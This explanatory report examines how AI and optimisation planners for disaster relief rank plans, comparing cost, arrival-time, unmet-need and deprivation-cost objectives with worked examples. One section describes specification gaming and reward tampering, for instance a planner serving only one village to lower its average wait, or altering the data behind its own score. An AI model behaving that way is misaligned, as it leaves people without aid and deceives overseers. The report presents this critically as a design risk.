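# Putting human suffering into the objectives of AI planners for disaster relief

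## What does a relief planner decide, and what is an objective function?

Disaster relief planners decide which supplies go to which people, in what order and by what means, after an earthquake, flood, war or epidemic cuts those people off from food, water, shelter or medical care. Relief agencies long did this mostly by experience and rules of thumb. Since the 1980s researchers have built computer models for the job using operations research, the applied mathematics of making the best use of limited resources, and more recently they have tried learning algorithms and language models. Every such program needs a way to rank plans. Many older models count money, distance or undelivered goods. Since 2013 some researchers have instead put a money value on the suffering that waiting causes, which they call deprivation cost, and others have added terms for fairness. The choice of measure matters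 because a program that optimises well will produce the plan with the best score, even if relief workers would have wanted a different one.

*The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs* (van Steenbergen, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2023) describes a fairly typical version of the planner's problem. Supplies arrive at a central warehouse at times nobody can predict exactly. Every six hours, say, the agency decides how much to send to each district, whether to send it by truck or drone, and how much to hold back for the next round. Vehicles have limited capacity, and each trip costs money. Aid workers in the districts report what they have left and estimate what they will need next.

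Supplies then have to travel from the local store to the people who need them, a stretch logisticians call the last mile. This stage often goes wrong even when supplies are plentiful. Apte (2010) recalls in *Humanitarian Logistics* that after the 2004 tsunami, the Indonesian city of Banda Aceh had large donations waiting but only one airstrip and one forklift. The choice of goods matters too. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya (2011) report in *Decision-making tools for distribution networks in disaster relief* that a US federal official told them that, in the official's experience, deliveries were slow because resources were used to carry the wrong goods, not because resources were lacking.

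### Why someone has to wait

Relief planners rarely have enough for everyone, so they have to decide whom to help as well as how to deliver the aid. The United Nations estimates that 234 million people currently need emergency aid, but its plan for 2027 covers only the 148 million in greatest need, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). In 2026, 31 million people with severe needs received no aid because of underfunding and lack of access, according to the UN count in Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, plans to assist 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026. In its statement on allAfrica (2026), the agency says it puts those facing the most severe hunger first.

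Transport can be as scarce as money. In June 2026, an earthquake and the landslides that followed cut off ten villages around Glan in the Philippines. South China Morning Post's *Filipino mayor begs for helicopters to fly food to isolated quake survivors* (2026) reported that the mayor had asked for helicopters to bring in food. When there are few helicopters, someone has to decide the order in which villages get supplies. Three months later, the Nepali town of Dhunche had relief supplies, but the roads beyond it were gone. The Kathmandu Post's *Dhunche has relief supplies* (2026) described villages that depended on helicopters, drones and temporary crossings. The places served last can wait a long time. Ten days after the August 2026 earthquake in western Colombia, some communities had still received little or no aid, according to Global Issues' *Colombia earthquake* (2026). A person's deprivation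 time is how long they have gone without a needed good.

Smilowitz and Dolinskaya, who interviewed 32 people from 21 organisations, found no standard procedure for such choices in the aid sector's published guidelines. The Sphere Handbook, a set of minimum standards that hundreds of aid organisations drew up together, called for 2,100 calories per person per day and for impartial aid according to need. It contained no procedure for when there isn't enough food for everyone. The emergency manuals of Florida and South Carolina had no such procedure either. In practice, agencies gave priority to the most vulnerable. In Sudan, for example, Médecins Sans Frontières restricted food aid to the most malnourished children and their families.

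A relief worker can settle such cases by judgement on the day, but a planning program must be given the rule beforehand, in a form it can calculate with.

### One truck, two villages

A decision variable is a quantity the planner can set, such as the number of water cans for a village or the road a truck takes. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, such as the requirement that the load fit in the truck. The objective function is the formula that the program minimises or maximises to choose among the plans that meet all the constraints.

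In a simple example, a depot has one truck and two villages to supply. The small village has 100 people and is 20 km from the depot, an hour's drive. The large village has 900 people and is 60 km away, a two-hour drive. Two roads join the villages: a damaged 50 km mountain track, which takes five hours, and a 70 km valley road, which takes two. The truck carries enough for everyone, and unloading takes no time. The constraints are that the truck must visit each village once and then return directly to the depot. The decision variables are the order of the visits and the road between the villages, so there are four possible plans.

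| Plan | Round trip | Reaches small village after | Reaches large village after | Average wait per person | Last arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, small village first | 130 km | 1 h | 6 h | 5.5 h | 6 h |
| Track, large village first | 130 km | 7 h | 2 h | 2.5 h | 7 h |
| Valley road, small village first | 150 km | 1 h | 3 h | 2.8 h | 3 h |
| Valley road, large village first | 150 km | 4 h | 2 h | 2.2 h | 4 h |

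With the same roads, truck and people, the best plan depends on the objective. If the objective is the shortest total distance, the truck should take the track. The loop is the same length in both directions, so direction doesn't affect the score, and the program may well return the plan with the longest average wait in the table. If the objective is the earliest average arrival, counted per person, the truck should take the valley road and visit the large village first. If the objective is to make the last arrival as early as possible, the truck should still take the valley road but visit the small village first.

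Average arrival time can be calculated over people or over villages, and on the valley road this choice reverses which village should go first. Averaged over villages, the wait is two hours with the small village first and three hours with the large village first. *The multi-depot minimum latency problem with inter-depot routes* treats these as separate objectives, one that adds up the arrival times and one that first multiplies each arrival time by the need at that stop.

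*Routing for Relief Efforts* (Campbell, Vandenbussche and Hermann, 2008) proposed minimising the average or the latest arrival time instead of cost, the usual objective in delivery routing. In an example from UTRC, an American university transport research centre, a truck leaves its depot at midnight with supplies for three places, B, C and D. The quickest round trip takes 20 hours and reaches B at 2 a.m., C at 10 a.m. and D at 6 p.m. If the truck goes to D before C, the trip takes 22 hours, but it reaches D at 6 a.m. and C at 2 p.m. The average wait falls from 10 hours to 7 hours 20 minutes, and the last delivery comes four hours sooner. The extra driving is on the empty run home, when nobody is waiting for the truck. People at C wait four hours longer, but the average falls because those at D wait twelve hours less.

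A constraint rules out any plan that breaks it, however well the plan scores on the objective. Suppose the agency with the two villages requires that help reach everyone within three hours. Only one of the four plans does this, the valley road with the small village first, so the program must return it even if the objective is to minimise the average wait. Visiting the large village first would cut the average wait by 0.6 hours, but it would break the three-hour limit. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya describe published models that minimise total unmet demand but require a minimum delivery to every recipient, which is one way to write a standard like Sphere's into a program.

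### Adding up what happens to different people

Behind the choice between average and last arrival lies an old problem of welfare economics, how to turn the fortunes of many people into a single number. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write it in a general form:

maximise W(U(d)), where d must belong to S.

Here d stands for the decisions and S for the set of decisions that the constraints allow. U converts the decisions into a benefit, or utility, for each person affected. W, the social welfare function, combines those benefits into one score. Most arguments about relief objectives concern either U, such as how bad a third day without water is compared with the first, or W.

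Three versions of W recur in the relief literature. The utilitarian rule is the plain sum of everyone's benefits. Maximin, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, scores a plan by the position of the worst-off person. A weighted sum counts a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off.

The two-village example includes both the utilitarian rule and maximin. Minimising the average wait is utilitarian because, for a fixed number of people, it also minimises the total wait. Minimising the time of the last arrival is maximin applied to waiting time. The planner could also use a weighted sum. If the small village ran out of water some days before the large one, the planner might give each of its residents a welfare weight of w, and everybody else a weight of 1. On the valley road, starting with the large village would then produce 900 × 2 + 100 × 4 × w weighted hours of waiting,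 and starting with the small village would produce 900 × 3 + 100 × 1 × w. The two totals are equal when w is 3, and the small village goes first when w is higher.

The mathematics does not determine w, so someone has to choose it. Chen and Hooker also review a family of functions called alpha fairness, in which a single parameter, also chosen by someone, controls how strongly the formula favours the worse off. Setting this parameter to zero gives the plain sum, and as it grows towards infinity the result approaches maximin.

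The same rules apply to quantities of goods. If the truck can carry only 800 rations for the 1,000 people, and each ration does equal good wherever it goes, then every split that hands out all 800 has the same sum, including one that leaves the small village with nothing. Maximin gives each person four fifths of a ration. That sounds fairer, but it leaves everybody short, and agencies do not always divide supplies evenly. Two international organisations told Smilowitz and Dolinskaya that they find the people with the greatest needs and make sure they receive enough to meet the Sphere standard. Some models also compare splits by adding a measure of inequality to the objective.

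### What counts as an AI planner

Optimisation programs for truck routes are decades old, and it is not obvious that they count as AI. Chen and Hooker use the term broadly, for all models and algorithms that can support decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to explain the EU's AI Act, list search and optimisation methods among the techniques that can make a system AI. They also exclude systems that merely speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so the legal status of an ordinary relief-routing program is unclear. This matters little here, because the question of what to optimise arises for any optimisation program, learning algorithm or language model that proposes or makes allocation decisions. This report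 calls all of them "AI planners".

These planners differ in how visible their objectives are. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers (1 if the truck takes the valley road, 0 if not) and others can take any value in a range (tonnes of rice). A person writes out the objective in full, and a solver searches for the plan with the best score, often proving that no better one exists. Learning algorithms, such as the two that van Steenbergen and colleagues designed, also work towards a written objective, but they rely on learned estimates of how a delivery now will affect the situation later. A language model may get only an instruction in ordinary words, such as "reach the most vulnerable first". The Commission's guidelines distinguish explicit objectives, which a developer encodes directly, from implicit ones, which an observer has to deduce from the system's behaviour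 or its underlying assumptions. A language model's working objective is likely to be at least partly implicit.

### Gaming by the optimiser, manipulation by people

The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose. A routing program's objective may be a low average arrival time, while the agency's purpose is to keep people alive and well. A plan that serves one usually serves the other, but not always.

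Sometimes the optimiser itself creates a gap between the objective's score and the outcome people want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, the designers wanted a learning program to place a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The program turned the red block upside down instead. A relief planner could do something similar if the formula averaged the wait only over people the truck reaches, and no constraint required the truck to visit both villages. The best-scoring plan would then be to serve only the small village, which gives an average wait of one hour and leaves 900 people with nothing. The program would have calculated correctly. Krakovna and colleagues place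 the fault in the specification of the task, and they warn that a stronger algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

Manipulation occurs when people or institutions change the reported data, or their own behaviour, to raise a measure of need. Suppose the formula is a sound one this time, the average wait of everyone in both villages, but the small village reports 350 residents when it has 100. The program now sends the truck there first, and the true average wait rises from 2.2 hours to 2.8. Any reported figure above 300 has this effect. This threshold matches the welfare weight of 3 above, because reporting three times as many people changes the sum in the same way as counting each person three times.

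An AI planner might also interfere with the data used to calculate its own score, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. This is a form of specification gaming because the optimiser does it, even if the false figures look just like those of a dishonest official. Specification gaming and false reporting by people need different remedies. An agency can deal with the skipped village by rewriting the formula to count everyone, or by adding the missing constraint. Neither change would help against the inflated headcount. The agency would have to check the number on the ground or reduce what a village could gain by exaggerating.

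## Why not simply minimise cost, travel time or unmet need?

Most relief models minimise something easier to measure than suffering. *Models for a Fair Humanitarian Relief Distribution* (Anaya-Arenas, Ruiz and Renaud, 2016) reports that half of the research on relief distribution minimised cost, a fifth maximised the demand met, and another fifth maximised the speed of response. Only about a tenth considered fairness. The older measures remain in use. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* (2025), for example, minimises total travel time alongside a measure of inequality in unmet demand.

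Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, criticised the usual ways of accounting for suffering in these models. They recommended minimising social cost instead, which is logistics cost plus a money value for people's suffering. Some objections to the older objectives are much stronger than others.

### Cost and arrival time

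The cost objective comes from commercial delivery. The program looks for the cheapest plan under the constraint that every place receives all it needs. Without that constraint, the cheapest plan would be to deliver nothing. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya consider this approach appropriate when an agency has already fixed the quantities and can count on the supplies. Their example is the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose relief plans specify how much to hand out and how to arrange contracts with suppliers. When supplies fall short, no plan satisfies the constraint.

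Even when there are enough supplies for everyone, the cheapest route can make people wait longer than necessary. Campbell and colleagues worked out bounds on how much the cheapest route can delay the last arrival and the average arrival. They extended these bounds to several trucks with limited capacity.

If cost means driving time and every road takes equally long in both directions, one truck on the cheapest route makes its last delivery within twice the earliest possible time. Let T be that earliest time. A truck that achieves T can drive home the way it came, so some round trip takes at most 2T. The cheapest round trip takes no longer, and its last delivery comes before the truck gets home. Similar reasoning shows that the route with the earliest last arrival needs at most twice the driving time of the cheapest one. In the UTRC example, the cheapest route made its last delivery after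 18 hours, when 14 were possible. The bound can fail if cost means kilometres. In the two-village example, the shortest loop reached the last village after six or seven hours, when three were possible.

A plan that minimises driving time can make the average wait many times longer than necessary, with no fixed upper limit on that multiple. Suppose nine hamlets lie right beside the depot and a tenth, of the same size, is ten hours away. The truck drives for 20 hours whichever hamlet it serves first. If it serves the nine first, the average wait is one hour. If it serves the distant hamlet first and the others on its return, the average wait is 19 hours. A program that minimises driving time could return either plan.

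Arrival time doesn't measure how much a truck brings, so models that minimise it usually require every delivery to be complete. It works better as an objective when the visit is the service. *A continuous approximation approach for assessment routing in disaster relief*, for example, minimises the sum of arrival times for teams that assess damage and needs.

Counting the places reached by a deadline is another way to reward speed, but the result can depend heavily on the deadline. Bayles (2014), in *Uncertainty in relief supply distribution*, gives an example in which a truck can start on either side of a small road network. If it starts on the right, it reaches its third place after five hours and its fourth after eight. If it starts on the left, it reaches its third after six hours and its fourth after seven. The better side therefore depends on whether the planner wants to reach three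 places or four. Bayles also warns that a program that counts places may visit four towns, each with 100 people in need, before a city with 10,000.

Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik (2012), in *Models for relief routing*, treated efficiency, meaning low cost, as only one of three goals. An earlier version (2011) defines the other two: efficacy is the extent to which a plan delivers quickly and sufficiently, and equity is the extent to which all recipients get comparable service. The researchers used mathematical analysis and computer tests to examine how each goal changes the routes and the distribution of supplies. They measured efficacy by weighting each arrival time by the amount delivered. This measure works only if a constraint requires full deliveries, since otherwise a plan that delivers nothing gets a perfect score of zero.

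Equity proved harder to define. According to Anaya-Arenas and colleagues, Huang's team tried three measures on a set of routing problems: how far recipients' shares deviate from one another, the standard deviation of the share of demand met, and a penalty for inequality built from straight-line segments. The choice of measure matters even with two villages. On the valley road, their arrival times are two hours apart in either direction, so a program that minimised only this gap would have no basis for choosing a direction.

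### Unmet need

When supplies cannot cover the need, a planner can tell the program to minimise unmet need. This objective still yields a plan, unlike a cost objective that requires full deliveries. *Vehicle Routing for Medical Supplies in Large-Scale Emergencies* (Liu, Han and Zhu) minimises both unmet demand and delays.

But as with the 800 rations for the two villages, the total doesn't show who goes short. Anaya-Arenas and colleagues say that in earlier work, models without an explicit fairness term could leave some distribution points with nothing while fully supplying others. Their industrial partner, Fujitsu Consulting (Canada), rejected such plans.

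The total also leaves out how long people have already waited. Suppose 500 people in one village ran out of food three days ago, 500 in another ran out this morning, and a truck brings 500 daily rations. Today's unmet need falls by 500 whichever village the truck goes to, but the first village is probably in greater danger. *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics* (Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, 2016) makes this point in its summary of the 2013 critique.

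Adding up the missed days would not fix this, because people who have not eaten for three days cannot eat three days' worth of food when the truck arrives. Demand for food is therefore non-additive. If the program added up the missed days anyway, it would count the first village as short of 1,500 rations, and sending them all to its 500 people would score as well as feeding 1,500 hungry people for a day. The village could save the surplus, but people elsewhere would go hungry in the meantime.

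Modellers can repair this error without putting a price on suffering. They can carry over unmet demand for durable goods, since a family that needed a tent on Monday still needs it on Thursday. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya describe a model by Balcik and colleagues that does this but treats missed demand for perishable goods as lost. Anaya-Arenas and colleagues let a missed delivery carry over for one period, then count it as lost and apply a much higher penalty.

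The failure to account for waiting is more serious, as an experiment by Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras shows. They modelled five distribution points with 100 people each, one to five hours from a warehouse that held a quarter of the supplies needed for ten days. When trucks had to carry full loads, the plan with the lowest social cost made six deliveries to each point, and people went 25.7 hours without supplies before each one. When trucks could carry smaller loads, the best plan made between 13 and 37 deliveries to each point, and nobody went without for more than 8.1 hours at a time. Both plans handed out the same 30,000 units, so they left the same total need unmet, but the plan with the shorter gaps cost $32,400 to deliver and the other cost $9,000. A program that minimised unmet need and used cost to break ties would choose the plan with the 25.7-hour gaps.

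### Penalties and minimum-service rules

A planner can also add a fixed penalty for every person the trucks miss that day. The size of the penalty then determines who gets help, and a low one is particularly bad for small, remote places. If a trip to a remote village of 100 people costs $1,000 and the penalty is $5 per person, skipping the village costs only $500, so the planner skips it. If nothing else changes, it makes the same choice every day and the village never gets a delivery. A village of 900 at the same distance would get one at once, because skipping it would cost $4,500.

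A fixed penalty for missing a deadline is also flawed because it is the same whether a delivery is an hour late or three days late. Once the deadline has passed, a plan that delivers sooner scores no better.

Raising the penalty creates a different problem. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras write that with a very high penalty and too few supplies, there may be no feasible solution. Strictly speaking, hard rules can make a problem infeasible but penalties can't, because a plan that incurs a penalty is still allowed. But a very large penalty outweighs everything else in the formula, so it works much like a hard rule.

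Some models use hard rules to set a minimum level of service, such as a minimum number of deliveries to each place or a maximum time between deliveries. In a shortage, it may be impossible to obey them. If an agency has 800 rations for 1,000 people and the rule is one full ration each, the solver will find no feasible plan. Someone then has to loosen the rule, perhaps by cutting everyone's ration or exempting a village. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras object that this process is arbitrary, because modellers end up altering the rules until a solution appears.

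This is a fair criticism of a modeller who adjusts the rules alone and without explanation. It applies less to an agency that openly decides which standard to relax. An infeasible result can also be useful, since the agency learns from it that it can't keep its promise to everyone.

Penalties that grow with the delay avoid many of these difficulties. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras accept that such penalties can lead to the same plan as minimising social cost, but only if they rise in line with deprivation cost and the model also counts the people still waiting when the planning period ends. The two approaches then differ mostly in name. Gutjahr and Fischer (2018) likewise note in *Equity and deprivation costs in humanitarian logistics* that deprivation cost can cover most of the criteria that earlier models used.

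### The case for simpler objectives

Simple objectives and fixed penalties are easier to compute. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras tried three methods to solve their full social-cost model, and all three failed. This was mainly because sending supplies to one place makes people wait longer everywhere else, which changes the value of each later delivery. They solved a smaller problem by assuming that there were enough trucks and deciding how much to send to each place before planning any routes.

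Simpler objectives may also need less information. Collecting data for a detailed model can take staff and money away from deliveries. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya suggest that it may be impossible for all but the largest organisations to assess needs and make complex allocation decisions. They favour delivering as much as possible as fast as possible early on, when needs are large and urgent, and equal shares during the longer recovery, when speed matters less and unequal treatment may cause political or social trouble.

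Minimising arrival time or unmet need alone also requires no price on suffering. But once a model combines several goals, someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras complain that the weights in such models reflect the modellers' preferences. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* avoids setting weights in advance by using the epsilon-constraint method, which minimises one goal while keeping the other below a ceiling. Repeating the calculation with different ceilings produces a list of plans with different trade-offs. Someone still has to make the value judgement, but they can compare actual plans first.

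The simpler objectives may also lead to much the same plan when supplies are nearly sufficient. The following results are for an urgently needed good in the five-point experiment, with full truckloads and social cost as the objective.

| Supplies as a share of need | Deliveries to nearest point | Deliveries to farthest point | Hours without supplies between deliveries, nearest point | Hours without supplies between deliveries, farthest point |
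|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 6 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 75% | 21 | 16 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0.2 |

With full supplies, people at the three nearest points go without only until the first truck arrives, and those at the two farthest also face gaps of about a quarter of an hour between later deliveries. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras conclude that minimising unmet demand would work just as well in this case. With 75% of full supplies, they consider equal shares a fairly good solution. With 25% or 50%, the best plan using full truckloads gives every point the same number of evenly spaced deliveries, which an agency could do without putting a price on suffering. But as the 25.7-hour gaps showed, a better plan exists when trucks can carry smaller loads.

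Minimising social cost and minimising unmet need no longer lead to the same plan for less urgent goods, even when there is enough for everyone. With 120,000 units available, the plan with the lowest social cost left 71,000 in the warehouse. The farthest point got seven deliveries in ten days, and people there went more than 21 hours without the good each time. One more trip would have cost $500 and prevented suffering valued at only about $426 under the formula. A plan that minimised unmet need would have included the trip. The choice between the two plans depends on whether $426 is the right value for that suffering.

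## How can suffering be given a price that rises with waiting time?

The $426 comes from a deprivation cost curve, a formula that turns the hours a person has gone without a good into a sum of money. Holguín-Veras and colleagues proposed such curves in 2013 as part of their social-cost objective. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras later built them into planning models that a computer can solve.

The idea of deprivation cost comes from welfare economics, which studies how the allocation of resources affects people's well-being. In normal times, what people pay for water gives some idea of how much they need it, but after a disaster there may be no shops left to buy it from. The relief agency pays for its trucks and drivers, but not for the thirst of the people it hasn't reached yet. That thirst is what economists call an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on others, and deprivation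 cost puts a money value on it.

### From hours to dollars

For a high-priority good, Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras set the deprivation cost per person at

e^(1.50 + 0.12t) − e^1.50 dollars,

where t is the deprivation time in hours and e is about 2.718. The subtraction makes the cost zero for someone who has not waited at all. Their curve for a low-priority good, e^(0.065t) − 1, rises more slowly.

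| Hours without the good | Cost per person, high-priority good | Cost per person, low-priority good |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $4.73 | $0.48 |
| 12 | $14.43 | $1.18 |
| 24 | $75.36 | $3.76 |
| 48 | $1,418 | $21.65 |
| 72 | $25,332 | $106.77 |

For the high-priority good, one person waiting 48 hours has a higher cost than 18 people waiting 24 hours each, combined. A planner that simply added up the hours would count that person the same as two people waiting 24 hours. Once a wait is long, the cost roughly doubles with every six additional hours.

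The curve contains two separate value judgements. Its shape determines how one person's suffering compares with another's, and its height determines how much money is worth spending on transport to relieve suffering. Multiplying every value on the curve by ten would still leave the 48-hour wait outweighing 18 shorter ones, but the planner would pay for more trips.

An exponential curve can't be taken literally for very long waits. At 240 hours, the length of the plans in the five-point experiment, the high-priority curve gives more than $14 trillion per person. Under the model's assumptions, the curve applies only up to the longest time a person could survive without the good. Researchers can estimate the numbers in the formula from surveys about what people would pay, as Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues did for drinking water in *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions*.

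### Adding up the cost of a plan

A relief plan is a list of deliveries, each with a place, an amount and an arrival time. Holguín-Veras and colleagues calculate its social cost as

logistics cost + deprivation cost at each delivery + deprivation cost outstanding at the end.

The logistics cost covers every trip, including return trips. For each delivery, the planner uses the curve to find the cost per person of the time people at that place have been waiting, then multiplies it by the number of people. The delivery resets their deprivation time to zero, and it starts rising again when the supplies run out. At the end of the plan, the planner makes the same calculation for everyone who is still without supplies, including people who never got a delivery.

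This formula doesn't need a target for how often each place should get supplies. If the agency can serve everyone on time, the deprivation costs are zero and the planner only minimizes transport costs.

In the example with one truck and two villages, both directions on the valley road are 150 km, so the logistics costs are equal. If both villages ran out of water just as the truck left, and the delivery lasts until the end of the plan, the deprivation cost is $1,370 when the truck starts with the large village and $1,805 when it starts with the small one. But if the small village ran out 12 hours earlier, the costs become $3,703 and $3,432, so the truck should go to the small village first.

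The order changes when the small village has been without water for about nine hours longer than the large one. Earlier, the planner had to give each resident of the small village a welfare weight of 3 for the same reversal. Here the weight comes from the curve, because the price of a further hour of waiting is about three times as high after nine more hours of deprivation. Someone still has to choose the curve, but the planner can then apply it to any village and any delay.

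### Counting the people a truck passes by

When a truck delivers to one village, people elsewhere keep waiting and their suffering grows. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras treat this added suffering as the opportunity cost of the delivery, and it can be far larger than the suffering the delivery relieves.

Suppose two villages of 100 people each, equally far from the depot, run out of water at the same moment. One truckload arrives after 24 hours and another after 48, each load supplies one village for a day, and the plan ends after 72 hours. On the high-priority curve, the deprivation costs are as follows.

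| Plan | Cost at deliveries | Cost outstanding at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One load to each village | $149,300 | $7,500 | $156,800 |
| Both loads to the same village | $7,500 | $2,533,200 | $2,540,700 |

If the program counted suffering only when a truck arrived, it would send both loads to the same village, because the suffering in a village that no truck reached would never enter the score. When the score also includes the cost outstanding at the end, this plan costs 16 times as much as sharing the loads between the villages.

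A single-period model, which plans one round of deliveries and then stops, can't calculate this cost because the people left out suffer after that round. About half of the models in the field were of this kind, according to Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras. A modeller could add a charge for leaving a village until the next round, but would have to guess when the village will get its delivery. That guess greatly affects the charge, because a further day without water costs $1,342 per person for people who have already waited one day and $23,914 for people who have waited two.

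Even a model with many periods has to end at some point, and a village that runs out of water an hour before then adds almost nothing to the score, although its people may wait a long time for more. A program could therefore let stocks run down towards the end of the plan. *An effective two-stage stochastic multi-trip location-transportation model with social concerns* (Moreno, Alem and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in a model based on the 2011 floods and landslides near Rio de Janeiro. It penalizes any need still unmet at the end at the highest value on the curve.

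Moreno and colleagues also avoid charging for the same hours twice. At each update, their model adds only the increase in cost since the previous update. If a program updates the costs every six hours and somebody waits 18 hours, the correct total is $34.38, because the cost at 18 hours already covers the whole wait. Adding the full value on the curve at each update would charge $4.73, then $14.43, then $34.38, for a total of $53.54.

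### How scarcity changes the best plan

In the five-point experiment, each person used one unit of the high-priority good per hour, so a full truckload of 1,000 units lasted 100 people for ten hours. A truck cost $50 per hour, and a round trip cost between $100 and $500, depending on the distance.

When supplies covered a quarter of the need, each point's six full loads lasted 60 of the 240 hours. The other 180 hours formed seven equal gaps of 25.7 hours, one before each delivery and one after the last load ran out.

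The gaps are equal because each additional hour of waiting costs more than the one before. If a person must go without for 48 hours in total, two gaps of 24 hours cost $151, gaps of 12 and 36 hours cost $347, and a single gap of 48 hours costs $1,418. Evening out the gaps lowers the total unless travel time or an earlier shortage makes the first wait longer.

The same steepness explains why distance did not affect the number of deliveries. Moving one of the six loads from the farthest point to the nearest would save the agency $400 in transport. But on the printed curve, deprivation cost would rise by nearly $29,000, because people at the farthest point would wait almost 32 hours between deliveries.

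If 75% of the needed supplies are available and each point starts with 18 loads, the same move would still save $400 but would add less than $100 in deprivation cost, because all the gaps are short and the curve is nearly flat there. The best plan therefore sends more loads to the nearest point than to the farthest.

| Supplies as a share of need | Deprivation cost | Logistics cost | Social cost |
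|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $304,668 | $9,000 | $313,668 |
| 50% | $56,985 | $18,000 | $74,985 |
| 75% | $19,744 | $25,800 | $45,544 |
| 100% | $1,579 | $35,100 | $36,679 |

Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras report these totals for full truckloads. Their printed curve gives deprivation costs about 7% higher in the scarcest case, probably because they rounded the formula's numbers before printing it. Deprivation makes up 97% of social cost when supplies are scarcest and 4% when they are sufficient. The planner therefore shifts from relieving suffering to saving money as supplies grow, even though the weights stay the same. Extra supplies are also worth the most when supplies are scarce. Raising supplies from 25% to 50% cuts social cost by $239,000, while raising them from 75% to 100% cuts it by less than $9,000.

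Smaller truckloads made a large difference only in the scarcest case. Even a small delivery resets the waiting time, so shorter gaps between deliveries reduced social cost in that case from $313,668 to $105,776.

The researchers also tested trucks that carried high-priority and low-priority goods together. Over the four supply levels, combined loads reduced total social cost by 11.6% compared with planning each good separately. Most of the saving was in transport, and deprivation cost fell by only 3.6%. The high-priority good largely determined the delivery schedule for both.

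### Lasting harm and identical people

In the model, a delivery removes all the harm caused by the wait before it. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras call such deprivation costs non-hysteretic. Costs are hysteretic if some harm remains after the delivery. The next wait then starts from a higher level of harm and may follow a different curve.

In the model, two 24-hour waits separated by a delivery cost $75 each. If the first wait did lasting damage, the second should probably cost more. The researchers accept that this hysteretic case is more general, but they chose the simpler one because it was easier to compute. The simplification seems reasonable for someone who goes thirsty for a few hours and then drinks. It is much harder to defend for the plan with seven gaps of more than a day, in which the last gap costs no more than the first. The simplification also makes frequent interruptions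 look better than they would if harm built up.

The full model represents death as a time limit. For each good, the modeller sets the longest time that people can survive without it. Once a place has waited longer than that, a constraint forbids any further delivery of the good, on the assumption that the people there have died. The deprivation cost is supposed to be high enough to make the planner avoid this outcome. An agency would have to handle the constraint with great care, because it relies only on elapsed time, and people may have found water that nobody reported.

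Holguín-Veras and colleagues' general formula allows the curve to vary with people's social and economic characteristics, but the 2016 model uses one curve for everybody. The reason is practical, since an agency that arrives after a disaster rarely has detailed data about individuals. A single curve also prevents the planner from valuing rich people's thirst more highly because they could pay more for water. But it counts a newborn and a healthy adult the same after 24 hours without water, even though the newborn is in greater danger.

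The full model also tracks a single waiting time for everyone at a distribution point. If there is too little for the whole population, the model records a shortage for all of them, so a delivery for 90 of 100 people counts as if nobody had received anything. *A Stochastic Lookahead Approach for Hurricane Relief Logistics Operations Planning Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Song and Eksioglu, 2020) makes the same assumption. Van Steenbergen and colleagues instead reduce the shortage in proportion to what arrived, so a partial delivery still counts. The stricter rule can favor waiting until there is enough to send for everyone, which may be the wrong decision if a few rations could keep the weakest alive.

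### Why the full model resisted solution

An ordinary routing program can treat the cost of each road as fixed, but in the full social-cost model, the value of a trip depends on every earlier delivery. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras considered this path dependence the hardest feature of their model.

Deliveries also make the deprivation cost drop suddenly to zero, so a small change in the plan can cause a large jump in the score. A program that improves a plan by small steps may get stuck on a plan that no small step improves, even when a very different plan would be better. The shape of the curve was less of an obstacle, because the problem was hardly any easier to solve when the researchers replaced the curve with straight lines.

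The three methods that failed on the full model were Lagrangian relaxation, subgradient optimisation and tabu search. Lagrangian relaxation turns difficult constraints into penalties, and subgradient optimisation adjusts such penalties step by step. Tabu search moves from plan to plan while avoiding recent ones.

In the simpler model behind the five-point results, every truck drives to one place and straight back. The researchers defend this, and their assumption that there are enough trucks, with evidence from Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. The United Nations was short of trucks there until it contacted local truckers. A Dominican church organisation replaced its network of staging areas with direct trips because small trucks could get through streets full of debris. The researchers concede that remote areas may have far fewer vehicles.

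The researchers tested how large a problem the simpler model could handle, using an invented disaster in New Orleans in which 11,731 people needed drinking water. With full supplies, the solver planned deliveries to 100 distribution points in 19 seconds. With a quarter of the supplies, it took 36 minutes to plan for 50 points and found no solution for 80. The model is therefore slowest when supplies are scarcest, which is also when deprivation cost matters most. The researchers don't expect this to be a serious obstacle, since relief groups usually deliver to 40 points at most.

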